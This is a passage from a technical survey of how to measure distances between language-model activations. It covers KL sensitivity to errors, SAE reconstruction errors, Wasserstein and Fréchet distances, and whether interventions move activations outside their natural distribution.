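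The gap persisted at every layer of GPT-2 Small, but it was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the larger models, layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss of significance to a fall in the condition number, the ratio of the largest sensitivity to the smallest. The explanation fits Qwen3-8B better than Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the condition number barely changed between layer 16 (about 4,000) and layer 24 (about 3,900), but the number of significant advantages over the Euclidean version and five other steering methods fell from 10 out of 18 to 1 out of 18. How $q$ lines up with the sensitive directions may matter more. A measure of this alignment had correlations of 0.50 and 0.62 with the gain at the two deepest layers, but almost no correlation at the earliest.

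We therefore shouldn't conclude that Euclidean distance is a good guide at those layers. The effective rank of $G$ was still about 4 to 6 there, and Mudarisov and colleagues found the largest differences between sensitive and insensitive directions late in the network.

The correction needs the Jacobian to account for the later layers. Wang and colleagues applied $H$, which describes sensitivity at the final vector, directly at earlier layers without the Jacobian. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, this caused a median of 1.35 to 3.56 times as much KL divergence over the other tokens as the pullback did. On GPT-2 Small, it was worse than plain Euclidean steering at three of the four layers.

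### What the correction costs

Computing all of $G$ for an 8-billion-parameter model would require thousands of Jacobian calculations at every step. Wang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying $G$ by one vector at a time. Each product takes two runs through the remaining layers and one backward pass. They use 140 products to find the 50 most sensitive directions, and include only the 1,000 most likely tokens in $H$. The initial calculation takes roughly as much computation as 280 runs through the remaining layers, and they do it once for each case.

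A researcher who already has a reconstruction can compute the exact KL divergence without $G$ or its small-error approximation, by substituting the reconstruction for the original activation and running the remaining layers once. $G$ is useful for comparing many possible errors before choosing one, or for training a model so that its errors fall in directions that have little effect on the output.

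Mudarisov and colleagues tried the second use by compressing language models and retraining them to match the originals, with and without a penalty that weights errors in hidden activations by their predicted effect on the output. The penalty reduced perplexity in 9 of 14 comparisons when added to a training loss based on reverse KL, 10 of 14 with a skewed version of KL, and 8 of 14 with ordinary KL, although with ordinary KL it raised average perplexity. The experiment compared this penalty only with no penalty, so it does not show that weighting errors by $G$ works better than penalising their Euclidean length.

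### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Some directions affect the output more than others, which also helps explain a dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a March 2024 experiment on GPT-2 Small, replacing residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as replacing them with random points at the same Euclidean distance from the originals. Giving the original activation the reconstruction's length barely changed the output, so shrinkage was not the cause. The result suggested that SAEs, though trained on Euclidean error, make errors in directions that affect the output especially strongly.

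Whether the errors are unusually harmful depends on what the random points represent. Liu and colleagues show that the average KL divergence from small errors in uniformly random directions is proportional to the trace of $G$, the sum of its eigenvalues. For errors of length $r$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G)}{d}$$

Dividing by $d$ averages the sensitivity over all directions, including those that don't affect the output. Suppose the output responds equally to 10% of directions and not at all to the others. A random error has, on average, 10% of its squared length in the sensitive directions. An SAE error of the same length, but with 30% of its squared length in those directions, would cause three times as much KL divergence, even though the other 70% would have no effect.

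Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic random errors. They drew two artificial activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, took the difference between the two, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. They also tried differences between two natural activations. Earlier work had moved the original activation towards another one, but Lee and Heimersheim rejected this method because it partly subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect by itself.

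Over about 2 million tokens, they confirmed that SAE errors changed the output much more than uniformly random errors did, but most of the gap disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, errors from SAEs with different numbers of active features produced nearly the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors. The match varied considerably between layers, so covariance does not fully explain the effect of SAE errors.

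A rough formula shows why matching the covariance changes the answer. If random errors have covariance proportional to Σ and a fixed length $r$, their average KL divergence is about

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

This is larger than the average for uniformly random errors if natural activations vary most in the directions to which the output is most sensitive. The experiment suggests that they do in GPT-2 Small, at least on average. But variance isn't a reliable measure of sensitivity, because the outlier coordinates dominate the variance but barely affect predictions.

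Lee and Heimersheim's result removes most of the reason to think that SAE errors are unusual, but it does much less to show that they are acceptable. This is because the difference between two unrelated activations contains information unrelated to the current text, and adding it at the same length did about as much damage as the SAE error. Both experiments also used GPT-2 Small and compared averages over tokens, which can hide a minority of very bad reconstructions. Mudarisov and colleagues confirmed that direction also matters in larger models, but they did not test SAE errors.

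### When an error is too large for the formula

Everything based on $G$ assumes a small error. In the two-token network, we can compare the formula with the exact KL divergence as $h_1$ moves farther from 2:

| Length of move | Formula | Exact, $h_1$ falls | Exact, $h_1$ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00052 | 0.00054 | 0.00051 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.33 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 6.68 | 1.07 |

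At a length of 0.1, the formula is within 3% of the exact value whether $h_1$ rises or falls. At a length of 5, it is too low by almost half when $h_1$ falls and nearly three times too high when $h_1$ rises.

Real networks can be less predictable because their later layers are nonlinear too. Mudarisov and colleagues compared the formula with the measured KL divergence and found that it predicted the results well for errors of moderate size, where the divergence was large enough to measure. It poorly predicted changes in the loss on real text. Unlike KL divergence, the loss is usually not at a minimum when the error is zero, so the first-order change in the loss dominates. If the first token is the correct one in our example, lowering $h_1$ to 1 raises the loss by 0.186, while raising it to 3 lowers the loss by 0.078, even though the KL divergence is positive in both cases.

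A formula that misestimates the size of an effect may still rank directions correctly. Wang and colleagues calculated a radius within which the approximation is guaranteed to be accurate, then tested the approximation in a synthetic model where they could find the best direction exactly. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius, yet the direction calculated from $G$ was almost identical to the best one, with a median cosine of at least 0.997. This is encouraging for steering, but the synthetic model may lack the abrupt changes that occur in a transformer.

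Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, give evidence that equal Euclidean distances can change the output unequally. They moved the last token's activation at layer 1 of GPT-2 Small in 100 steps of length 0.5, for a total of 50. A typical activation has a length of about 56. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured the Euclidean distance between the final-layer activations of the changed and unchanged runs.

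The distance grew slowly at first, in a region called an activation plateau, then rose sharply. On average, the steepest rise came after the activation had moved about 21 towards another natural activation, or about 26 towards a random point with the same mean and covariance statistics. A matrix calculated at the starting point describes the gentle slope of the plateau and cannot predict where it ends. An error that does little harm at a length of 5 may therefore do much more harm at a length of 25 than the formula predicts.

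### A plateau that KL divergence can create

Giglemiani and colleagues measured distance at the final layer instead of output KL because KL divergence made the plateaus harder to study. When they moved activations in a straight line just before the unembedding matrix, the KL curve still looked like a step. No transformer layers remained to absorb small errors, so the flat start of the curve must have come from the softmax or from KL divergence itself.

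The two-token network behaves the same way. As $h_1$ falls from 2 to −8, the logit changes at a constant rate, but the first tenth of the move produces only 1% of the final KL divergence. KL starts with zero slope and at first grows roughly with the square of the distance, then almost linearly once the other token has become the likely one. A KL curve that starts flat and then rises steadily therefore does not prove that the network corrects small errors.

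Euclidean distance at the final layer does not flatten the start of the curves in this way. Its curves began with straight sections of different slopes, which the KL curves tended to hide. Euclidean distance was more informative than KL divergence here because Giglemiani and colleagues wanted to know how the network transforms a disturbance through the layers.

The choice of measure affected the shape of the curves more than the paper's main comparison. Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations from SAE features. Those that copied the relationships between features in natural activations behaved more like natural targets under both measures.

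### Matching the output by another route

If the later layers respond unequally to errors, one remedy is to train SAEs to preserve the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They inserted each reconstruction into the network and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original, plus the usual penalty on feature strengths. The network's weights stayed fixed. They call these end-to-end SAEs and ordinary ones local SAEs.

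For the same average number of active features, the end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the rise in loss that local SAEs caused. Braun and colleagues then selected three SAEs with similar losses for closer study:

| Training target at layer 6 | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (local) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
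| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed only 40% as many active features as the local one for almost the same loss. Giving the local SAEs larger dictionaries, or training them on twice as much text, did not noticeably narrow the gap. This is strong evidence that training an SAE to minimise Euclidean error makes it use features for details that don't affect the output.

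The output-trained SAE achieved this with much worse Euclidean reconstructions at layer 6 and every later layer, so the network reached a similar prediction through different intermediate activations. Training with another random seed also produced quite different features, so many sets of features can match the output about equally well. A low output KL is therefore not enough to identify which features the network itself uses.

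When Lee and Heimersheim extended the error of an end-to-end SAE to greater lengths in the same direction, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose sharply from a length of about 50. Extending the errors of local SAEs gave curves close to the covariance-matched baseline. The end-to-end errors are large but lie in directions where the output changes unusually little up to a certain length, so a longer error in the same direction may not be harmless.

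Braun and colleagues trained a third kind of SAE to address the change of path, adding the squared error in all later layers to the training loss. With this SAE, activations in later layers were almost as close to the originals as with the local SAE, and its features were similar across random seeds. It used more features per token than the purely end-to-end version but far fewer than the local one. Training the end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the local ones. The third version's results are a good reason to use KL divergence to check the prediction and Euclidean distance at later layers to check the path.

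### Better predictions and higher KL

KL divergence alone may not be enough to support even a claim about outputs. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions let the model predict real text with lower loss than the original activations do. With 64 active features, its normalised squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a standard TopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest features. Its KL divergence from the original output was also higher, at 495 compared with 109. The KL figures are probably totals over many tokens, since an average of 495 nats per token would be implausible alongside a lower loss.

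According to the paper, the SAE removes parts of the activation that do not help prediction and shifts probability towards the correct next token. Both changes move the network away from its original behaviour, so they raise the squared error and the KL divergence. On this view, the higher values indicate sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction.

This defence is reasonable if the goal is to predict text. But if the goal is to explain the original network, a better prediction is still a departure from it, and the TopK SAE is more faithful by both measures. The lower loss also doesn't show that all the extra KL divergence comes from better predictions, because a reconstruction could raise the probability of the correct token and also rearrange the probabilities of the others. Computing the KL divergence over only the incorrect tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to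 sum to one, would help separate the two effects. If it were close to zero, nearly all the change would be a shift of probability to or from the correct token.

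## Wasserstein distance between clouds of activations

Some errors in a set of replacement activations can be hard to see one activation at a time. For example, an SAE that makes its features too weak produces reconstructions that are less spread out than natural activations, and a steering vector shifts a whole cloud in one direction. Wasserstein distance measures such differences by treating each cloud as a pile of mass and finding the least total movement needed to turn one pile into the other.

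### Transport plans

Suppose one cloud has $n$ points $x_i$, each with mass 1/n, and the other has $m$ points $y_j$, each with mass 1/m. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $\pi_{ij}$ that give the mass moving from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Each row must sum to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so that all the mass leaves the first cloud and fills the second. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

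$$W_p = \left(\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, D(x_i, y_j)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $D$ is the ground distance between two points, usually Euclidean distance. For example, suppose the first cloud has points at 0 and 6 and the second has points at 0, 3 and 6, with each cloud's mass split equally among its points. The best plan leaves a third of the mass at 0 and a third at 6, and moves the remaining sixth at each end to 3. W1 is the mass moved times the distance it moves, which is 2 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.

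The p in W_p determines how heavily long moves count. It is independent of the p in Lp, so the ground distance can stay Euclidean for any choice of p. If one activation in a thousand moves by 1,000 and the rest don't move, W1 is 1 and W2 is about 31.6.

When both clouds have the same number of points, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. In one dimension, we can find it by sorting both lists and matching them in order. For example, the values 1, 9, 4 and 12, 2, 3 become 1, 4, 9 and 2, 3, 12, with moves of 1, 1 and 3, so W1 is 1.67 and W2 is 1.91. Crossing matches never reduces the total distance. If a < b and c < d, matching a with d and b with c makes the total squared distance 2(b − a)(d − c) larger than matching them in order.

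Gaussians also have an exact formula. For means $\mu_0, \mu_1$ and covariances $\Sigma_0, \Sigma_1$,

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1 - 2\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

If the two covariances have the same principal directions, the second term is the sum of squared differences between the standard deviations along those directions. Researchers who fit Gaussians to network features call the whole expression the Fréchet distance. It is a squared distance, so doubling all the activations quadruples it.

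### Movement and overlap

KL divergence depends on how much two distributions overlap, and Wasserstein distance on how far the mass has to move:

| Distributions | W2 | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at 0; all mass at 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| All mass at 0; all mass at 100 | 100 | infinite | 1 |
| N(0, 1); N(1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| The previous pair, multiplied by 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

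When two distributions sit on separate points, KL and total variation don't depend on how far apart the points are. For overlapping Gaussians, KL has the advantage of being independent of units, because applying the same invertible map to both distributions leaves it unchanged. W2, however, scales with the activations, so we need to know their size to interpret a W2 of 10.

The choice of distance can change whether two models appear to agree. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) compared the credit scores that two causal models predicted for the same loan applicants. Averaged over two interventions, W2 was 0.039, KL was 0.591 and total variation was 0.428. With a threshold of 0.1, the models agree under W2 but disagree under KL and total variation. Álvarez explains that the distributions were narrow and slightly shifted. Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.036 and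 means 0.039 apart would give almost the same results, with a W2 of 0.039, a KL of 0.59 and a total variation of 0.41. Because a small shift is enough to separate narrow distributions, W2 needs a different threshold from KL and total variation.

### The right cloud with the wrong pairs

When a replacement swaps the activations 0 and 10, the Wasserstein distance is zero because the best plan matches each point with an identical one. Leaving each activation matched with its own reconstruction is only one possible plan, and the best plan can't cost more. Therefore

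$$W_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2$$

A small paired error guarantees a small Wasserstein distance, but the reverse does not hold. If we randomly shuffle the activations among tokens, the cloud stays the same, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 2. Replacing every activation with the mean gives a lower FVU of 1, even though it collapses the cloud to a point. The Fréchet distance and a KL divergence between fitted densities are also zero for the shuffled activations. None of these three distances depends on which input produced which point, so none can replace a paired error.

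It is possible to compare clouds without losing the pairing if each input has a cloud of its own. This is the case in a stochastic network, where repeated runs on one input give different activations. For two such networks, Duong and colleagues define a stochastic shape metric

$$d = \min_Q \left(\operatorname{average}_z\; \mathcal{D}^2\big(F(z),\, G(z)Q\big)\right)^{1/2}$$

where $F(z)$ and $G(z)$ are the clouds that the networks produce on input $z$, and $Q$ is one rotation or reflection for all inputs. Swapping the clouds of two inputs would now usually increase the distance.

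Duong and colleagues needed a distance $\mathcal{D}$ that still made sense as the noise shrank and each cloud became a point. This ruled out not only KL but also total variation and Hellinger distance, which approach a constant that doesn't depend on how far apart the points are. With Wasserstein distance, the whole metric becomes the Procrustes distance between ordinary networks. They also considered energy distance, which for independent draws X, X′ from one cloud and Y, Y′ from the other is

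$$\mathcal{E} = \left(\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert\right)^{1/2}$$

Energy distance uses the average distance between random pairs of points, so it doesn't require optimising a transport plan. If each cloud is a single point, it is the square root of the Euclidean distance between them.

They tested the metric on 99 artificial networks that had the same average activations, up to a rotation, but noise of different sizes and correlations. Distances between average activations did not distinguish the networks. Comparing only the covariances did not distinguish positively correlated noise from negatively correlated noise, because a 90-degree rotation turns one into the other. W2, which includes both the means and the covariances, recovered the two-dimensional grid from which they had built the networks.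 This is a good reason to keep both terms of the Gaussian formula, although the networks had only two coordinates and exactly Gaussian noise.

### The ground distance

Wasserstein distance has the same faults as its ground distance. With a Euclidean ground distance, a few outlier coordinates can determine most of the distance, and a shift in a direction that later layers ignore counts as much as an equally large shift that changes the output. Multiplying the activations in both clouds by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of natural activations gives a Mahalanobis ground distance. This corrects for differences in scale between directions, but it doesn't account for which directions affect the output.

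Being able to choose the ground distance can also be an advantage. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that predicts the features of animals. Its task layer has 24 units, and a mask of 24 zeros and ones specifies which units to switch off. For each of 36 tasks, they computed a probability distribution over masks that favors those that let the network still perform well.

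The paper compared two tasks using a symmetrised KL divergence and a Wasserstein distance. The ground distance between two masks was the number of units on which they differ. Moving 10% of the probability from one mask to another gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 if the masks differ in one unit and 2.4 if they differ in all 24. The KL divergence would be the same in both cases if the two destination masks had the same initial probability.

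The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of tasks. Wasserstein distance agreed more closely with the cosine similarity between the tasks' activations, at 0.89. This may be because counting differing units and comparing activation vectors both rate tasks as more similar when they rely on the same units. The high correlation does not show which measure is right, and results from a network with 24 task units may not hold for large networks.

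### Exact, blurred and sliced distances

Finding the exact plan is expensive. Two clouds of 10,000 activations have 100 million distances between them, and the running time of standard exact methods grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. Sinkhorn regularisation makes the problem easier by adding a penalty, with strength ε, on plans that concentrate mass in few entries. With cost $C_{ij} = D(x_i, y_j)^p$, the best plan has the form

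$$\pi_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$$

The algorithm alternately adjusts the $u_i$ to correct the row sums and the $v_j$ to correct the column sums until both are right.

Some software takes a blur length b instead of ε and sets ε = bᵖ. Differences between points much closer together than b then have little effect on the plan. A sensible b depends on the activations. For independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, squared distances in 4,096 dimensions average 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. A blur of 0.05 makes ε = 0.0025 for squared distances, so the plan is practically exact but may take very many iterations to find. A blur of 90 makes ε = 8,100. Two destinations whose costs differ by 181 then get almost equal mass, in a ratio of 0.98, so each point's mass spreads over nearly the whole other cloud.

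Blurring also gives a cloud a positive distance from itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each cloud's regularised transport cost to itself. As the blur grows, the corrected value approaches the squared energy distance if the cost function is Euclidean distance. If the cost function is squared Euclidean distance, the value approaches the squared distance between the means, so information about spread is lost. A Sinkhorn result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the blur, the cost function and whether this correction was applied.

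Sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the matching problem by projecting both clouds onto many random directions and applying the sorting rule along each one, which is easy even for a million points. The result is on a different scale from the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Shifting a cloud by 10 in 4,096 dimensions moves its projection onto a random unit direction by 10/64, or 0.16, in root mean square. The result also depends on which directions are drawn, and *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) cites poor reproducibility as a drawback. For a pure shift, the squared sliced distance varies by about 14% between sets of 100 directions, and by 1.4% between sets of 10,000.

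Using the coordinate axes as the directions removes this randomness. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes LinEAS, a method that learns how to alter activations at several layers at once. Its loss sums the squared one-dimensional W2 over all coordinates. This sum ignores relationships between coordinates. For example, if two Gaussian clouds have variance 1 in each coordinate, but the correlation is 0.99 in one cloud and −0.99 in the other, the sum is zero even though the true W2 is 1.85.

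### Why two natural samples look different

All these methods work on samples, and the Wasserstein distance between two samples can be far larger than the distance between the distributions they came from. Duong and colleagues note that the error of an estimate from n points in d dimensions shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In 4,096 dimensions, halving the error would take 2^4096, or about 10^1233, times as many points. If the activations vary in only 50 directions, it would still take about 10^15 times as many.

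Estimating W1 from samples can produce a large error because distances concentrate. For the same Gaussian activations, two random points are about 90.5 apart. If we draw two separate samples of 1,000 points, the average distance from a point in one sample to its nearest point in the other is still about 88. Every point must move to some point in the other sample, so W1 is at least 88, even though both samples come from the same distribution. With a million points in each sample, W1 is still at least 86.

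To interpret an estimate of 88, we therefore need to compare it with the distance between two separate samples of natural activations of the same size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes such a baseline when it applies earth mover's distance to interventions.

The baseline can hide a real difference. If we shift the second cloud by 10, the true distance is 10, but the estimate rises only from about 88 to 88.6. The squared estimate rises by about 100, the square of the true distance, so for a pure shift, subtracting the squared baseline works better than comparing the raw values.

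A result below the baseline isn't necessarily good either. If we replace every activation with the mean, each natural activation is about 64 from its replacement, so the Wasserstein distance is about 64, below the natural baseline of 88. Energy distance avoids this error because it subtracts the distances within each cloud. Before the square root, it is 0 between two natural clouds (90.5 − 45.25 − 45.25) and about 19 between natural activations and a cloud collapsed to the mean (64 − 45.25 − 0). Duong and colleagues add that estimates of energy distance converge much faster in high dimensions.

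The distance also depends on which inputs produced the clouds. If we compare activations with their own reconstructions, the Wasserstein distance can't exceed the paired error, so an error of 57.6 would guarantee a distance well below the baseline of 88. That baseline compares activations from different inputs, so the reconstructions should also come from inputs outside the natural sample.

Sampling error matters less when it affects every comparison by a similar amount. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) divides a language model's written solutions into overlapping spans of equal length. It computes the W1 distance between each span's activations and those of spans from solutions with the opposite outcome, then uses the smallest distance to set the weight of the span's tokens in training. Sampling error probably inflates all these distances, but the method depends on how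 they rank across spans. Differences in spread within the spans could still affect that ranking.

With a baseline, researchers can detect small differences. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to generate masks because computing the full distribution of masks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. They compared 100,000 generated masks with 100,000 from the true distribution, and used another 100,000 true masks as the baseline. The curves looked almost identical, but the approximation's average Wasserstein distance fell within the true distribution's 95% confidence interval for only 3 of the 36 tasks.

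### Fréchet distance on language model activations

Fitting a Gaussian to each cloud reduces the sampling error but does not remove it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that when one distribution is known and the other is estimated from n samples, the usual estimate can be too high by order d²/n. The covariance matrix has d² entries, each with a squared error of order 1/n, and these errors add up.

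For Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, the excess is about d²/(4n), or twice that if both distributions are estimated. Two natural samples of 50,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions would have a Fréchet distance of about 168. Its square root is about 13, which is much closer to zero than the 86 or more for unfitted clouds.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, report this baseline for real language models. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps, to generate residual-stream activations from the middle layer of two Llama models. They then compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones, taking one real token per document:

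| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B (2,048 coordinates) | Llama 8B (4,096 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Best generated activations | 0.53 | 5.93 |

For both Llama models, the generated activations were closer to the real distribution than the SAE reconstructions were, even though the SAEs had the advantage of starting from real activations while the diffusion models started from noise. For Llama 8B, subtracting the baseline leaves a Fréchet distance of 4.31 for the SAE and 3.33 for the generated activations. The subtraction is approximate, because the sampling bias depends on the distribution. The table does not show that the SAE for Llama 8B was worse than the one for Llama 1B, because the Fréchet distance depends on the scale and number of coordinates.

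Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. This is true of a plot of the two directions with the most variance, but for Llama 8B the Fréchet distance is still more than twice the baseline. Because of the swapped-pair problem, a low Fréchet distance also can't show that a reconstruction preserves the right information about its input.

Luo and colleagues tested that separately by adding noise to real activations, removing it with the diffusion model and putting the results back into Llama 8B. The loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the SAE. They suggest that the SAE's reconstructions lie farther from the natural distribution. The noisy activations may also have retained more information than the SAE's few active features, since the experiment did not control for how much information each method kept.

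### Lessons from image generation

Fréchet distance became popular through Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using 2,048 features from the Inception image classifier. FID's problems are likely to recur when Fréchet distance is used to compare activations.

Sampling bias can reverse an FID ranking even when both estimates use the same number of samples, because the bias depends on each distribution's covariance. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs examples of this, in which the distribution closer to the target usually has the higher estimated FID. Chen and colleagues note that one of these examples is exactly Gaussian, with 2,048 dimensions, and still gives the wrong order consistently at 50,000 samples. The 2018 paper also proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

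The largest part of the bias is proportional to 1/n, so a simple correction can cancel it. We compute the distance once with N/3 samples and once with the other 2N/3, then double the second result and subtract the first. If the bias is a/n, the remaining bias is 2 × 3a/(2N) − 3a/N = 0. According to Chen and colleagues, this reduces the number of samples needed for a fixed error from order d² to order d^1.5, and their own estimator reduces it to order d. For d = 4,096 coordinates, ignoring constant factors, these are about 17 million, 262,000 and 4,096 samples. The proofs assume Gaussian data, but the corrections also reduced the error in their tests on real image features. In some of those tests, the uncorrected estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000 samples.

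FID can also get worse as individual images get better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied an image generator for which taking more sampling steps raised the average score from a model of human preferences but also raised FID. They divided the Fréchet distance among directions. If T(x) is the point to which the optimal plan moves x, a unit direction w contributes

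$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(w^\top(x - T(x))\big)^2\right]$$

and the contributions of d directions at right angles to each other add up to the total. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance and two-thirds of its increase with more steps. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and more steps moved the generated images farther towards the simple end than the reference photographs. FID had therefore detected a real difference in composition, but not a loss of quality in individual images. The same calculation on activations could show whether one outlier coordinate accounts for most of a Fréchet distance.

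### What two moments miss

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a Wasserstein distance, and notes that image features often aren't Gaussian. FID uses only the means and covariances, so it can be zero even when the distributions are different. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance. In one dimension, a distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean and variance as N(0, 1), so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, while the true W2 is 0.64.

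Differences of this kind can affect how a language model processes activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural ones. For both kinds, they divided the length of a layer's output by the length of its input. Natural activations generally grew, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers.

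A threshold on this ratio separated natural and synthetic activations well. Finlayson and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B.

The Fréchet distance between these natural and synthetic distributions is zero by construction, so any positive estimate reflects sampling error. The full Wasserstein distance would be positive, but at realistic sample sizes the estimation error could easily hide it. Random slices may not help much either, because projecting high-dimensional data onto a random direction mixes many coordinates and tends to produce a nearly Gaussian distribution.

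Finlayson and colleagues made a second kind of synthetic activation by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural activations. This preserves every coordinate's distribution exactly, so a distance that compares one coordinate at a time, such as the LinEAS loss, would be zero. But the shuffled activations were even easier to identify than the Gaussian ones.

As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network corrects errors. A test based on growth could therefore miss a replacement if it measures the activations many layers later.

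## Does distance from natural activations show that an intervention misleads?

Distance from natural activations does not reliably show whether an intervention misleads. An activation can be far away for harmless reasons, or close by and still set off an abnormal computation. Researchers often treat distance as a warning sign because an intervention can create an activation that no ordinary input would produce, and later layers may respond with computations they never perform on ordinary inputs. In that case, the experiment shows what the network can be made to do, but not how it normally works.

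### How interventions leave the natural cloud

Replacing a whole activation with one from another run yields a natural activation, but combining parts of two activations may not. Grant and colleagues give the example of a class whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If a patch takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. They prove that every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contains points whose mixture falls outside it.

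Distributed alignment search (DAS) combines activations along learned directions instead of coordinates. Suppose a researcher thinks that a layer stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In its simplest form, DAS learns one direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces only the part of the target activation that lies along it:

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

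Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ until the network answers as if only the subject's number had changed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer. More general versions learn a matrix and swap several coordinates of the transformed activation.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations in language models:

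| Intervention | Model and layer | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference between two conditions' average activations | Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions each |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
| A variant of DAS | A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama | 1,000 |

The experiment measured the Euclidean distance from each edited activation to the natural one it was meant to match. It also estimated the earth mover's distance between the sets of edited and natural activations, using the Sinkhorn method with a blur of 0.05. For all three interventions, the earth mover's distance exceeded the baseline between two sets of natural activations. The size of these distances is hard to interpret because the paper's formula averages unsquared distances, while the reported software setting, p = 2, uses squared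 distances. But the results support the claim that common interventions move activations outside their natural distribution, even when they produce the intended behaviour.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. If an intervention adds $v$ to an activation $h$, and the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, however long $v$ is. A change that passes through several layers without affecting the output is also harmless, but only if the researcher's claim is about the output, because the change could still undermine a claim about the layers in between.

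A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds up three ReLU units and assigns class A if the total is positive:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

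Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this vector to both class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
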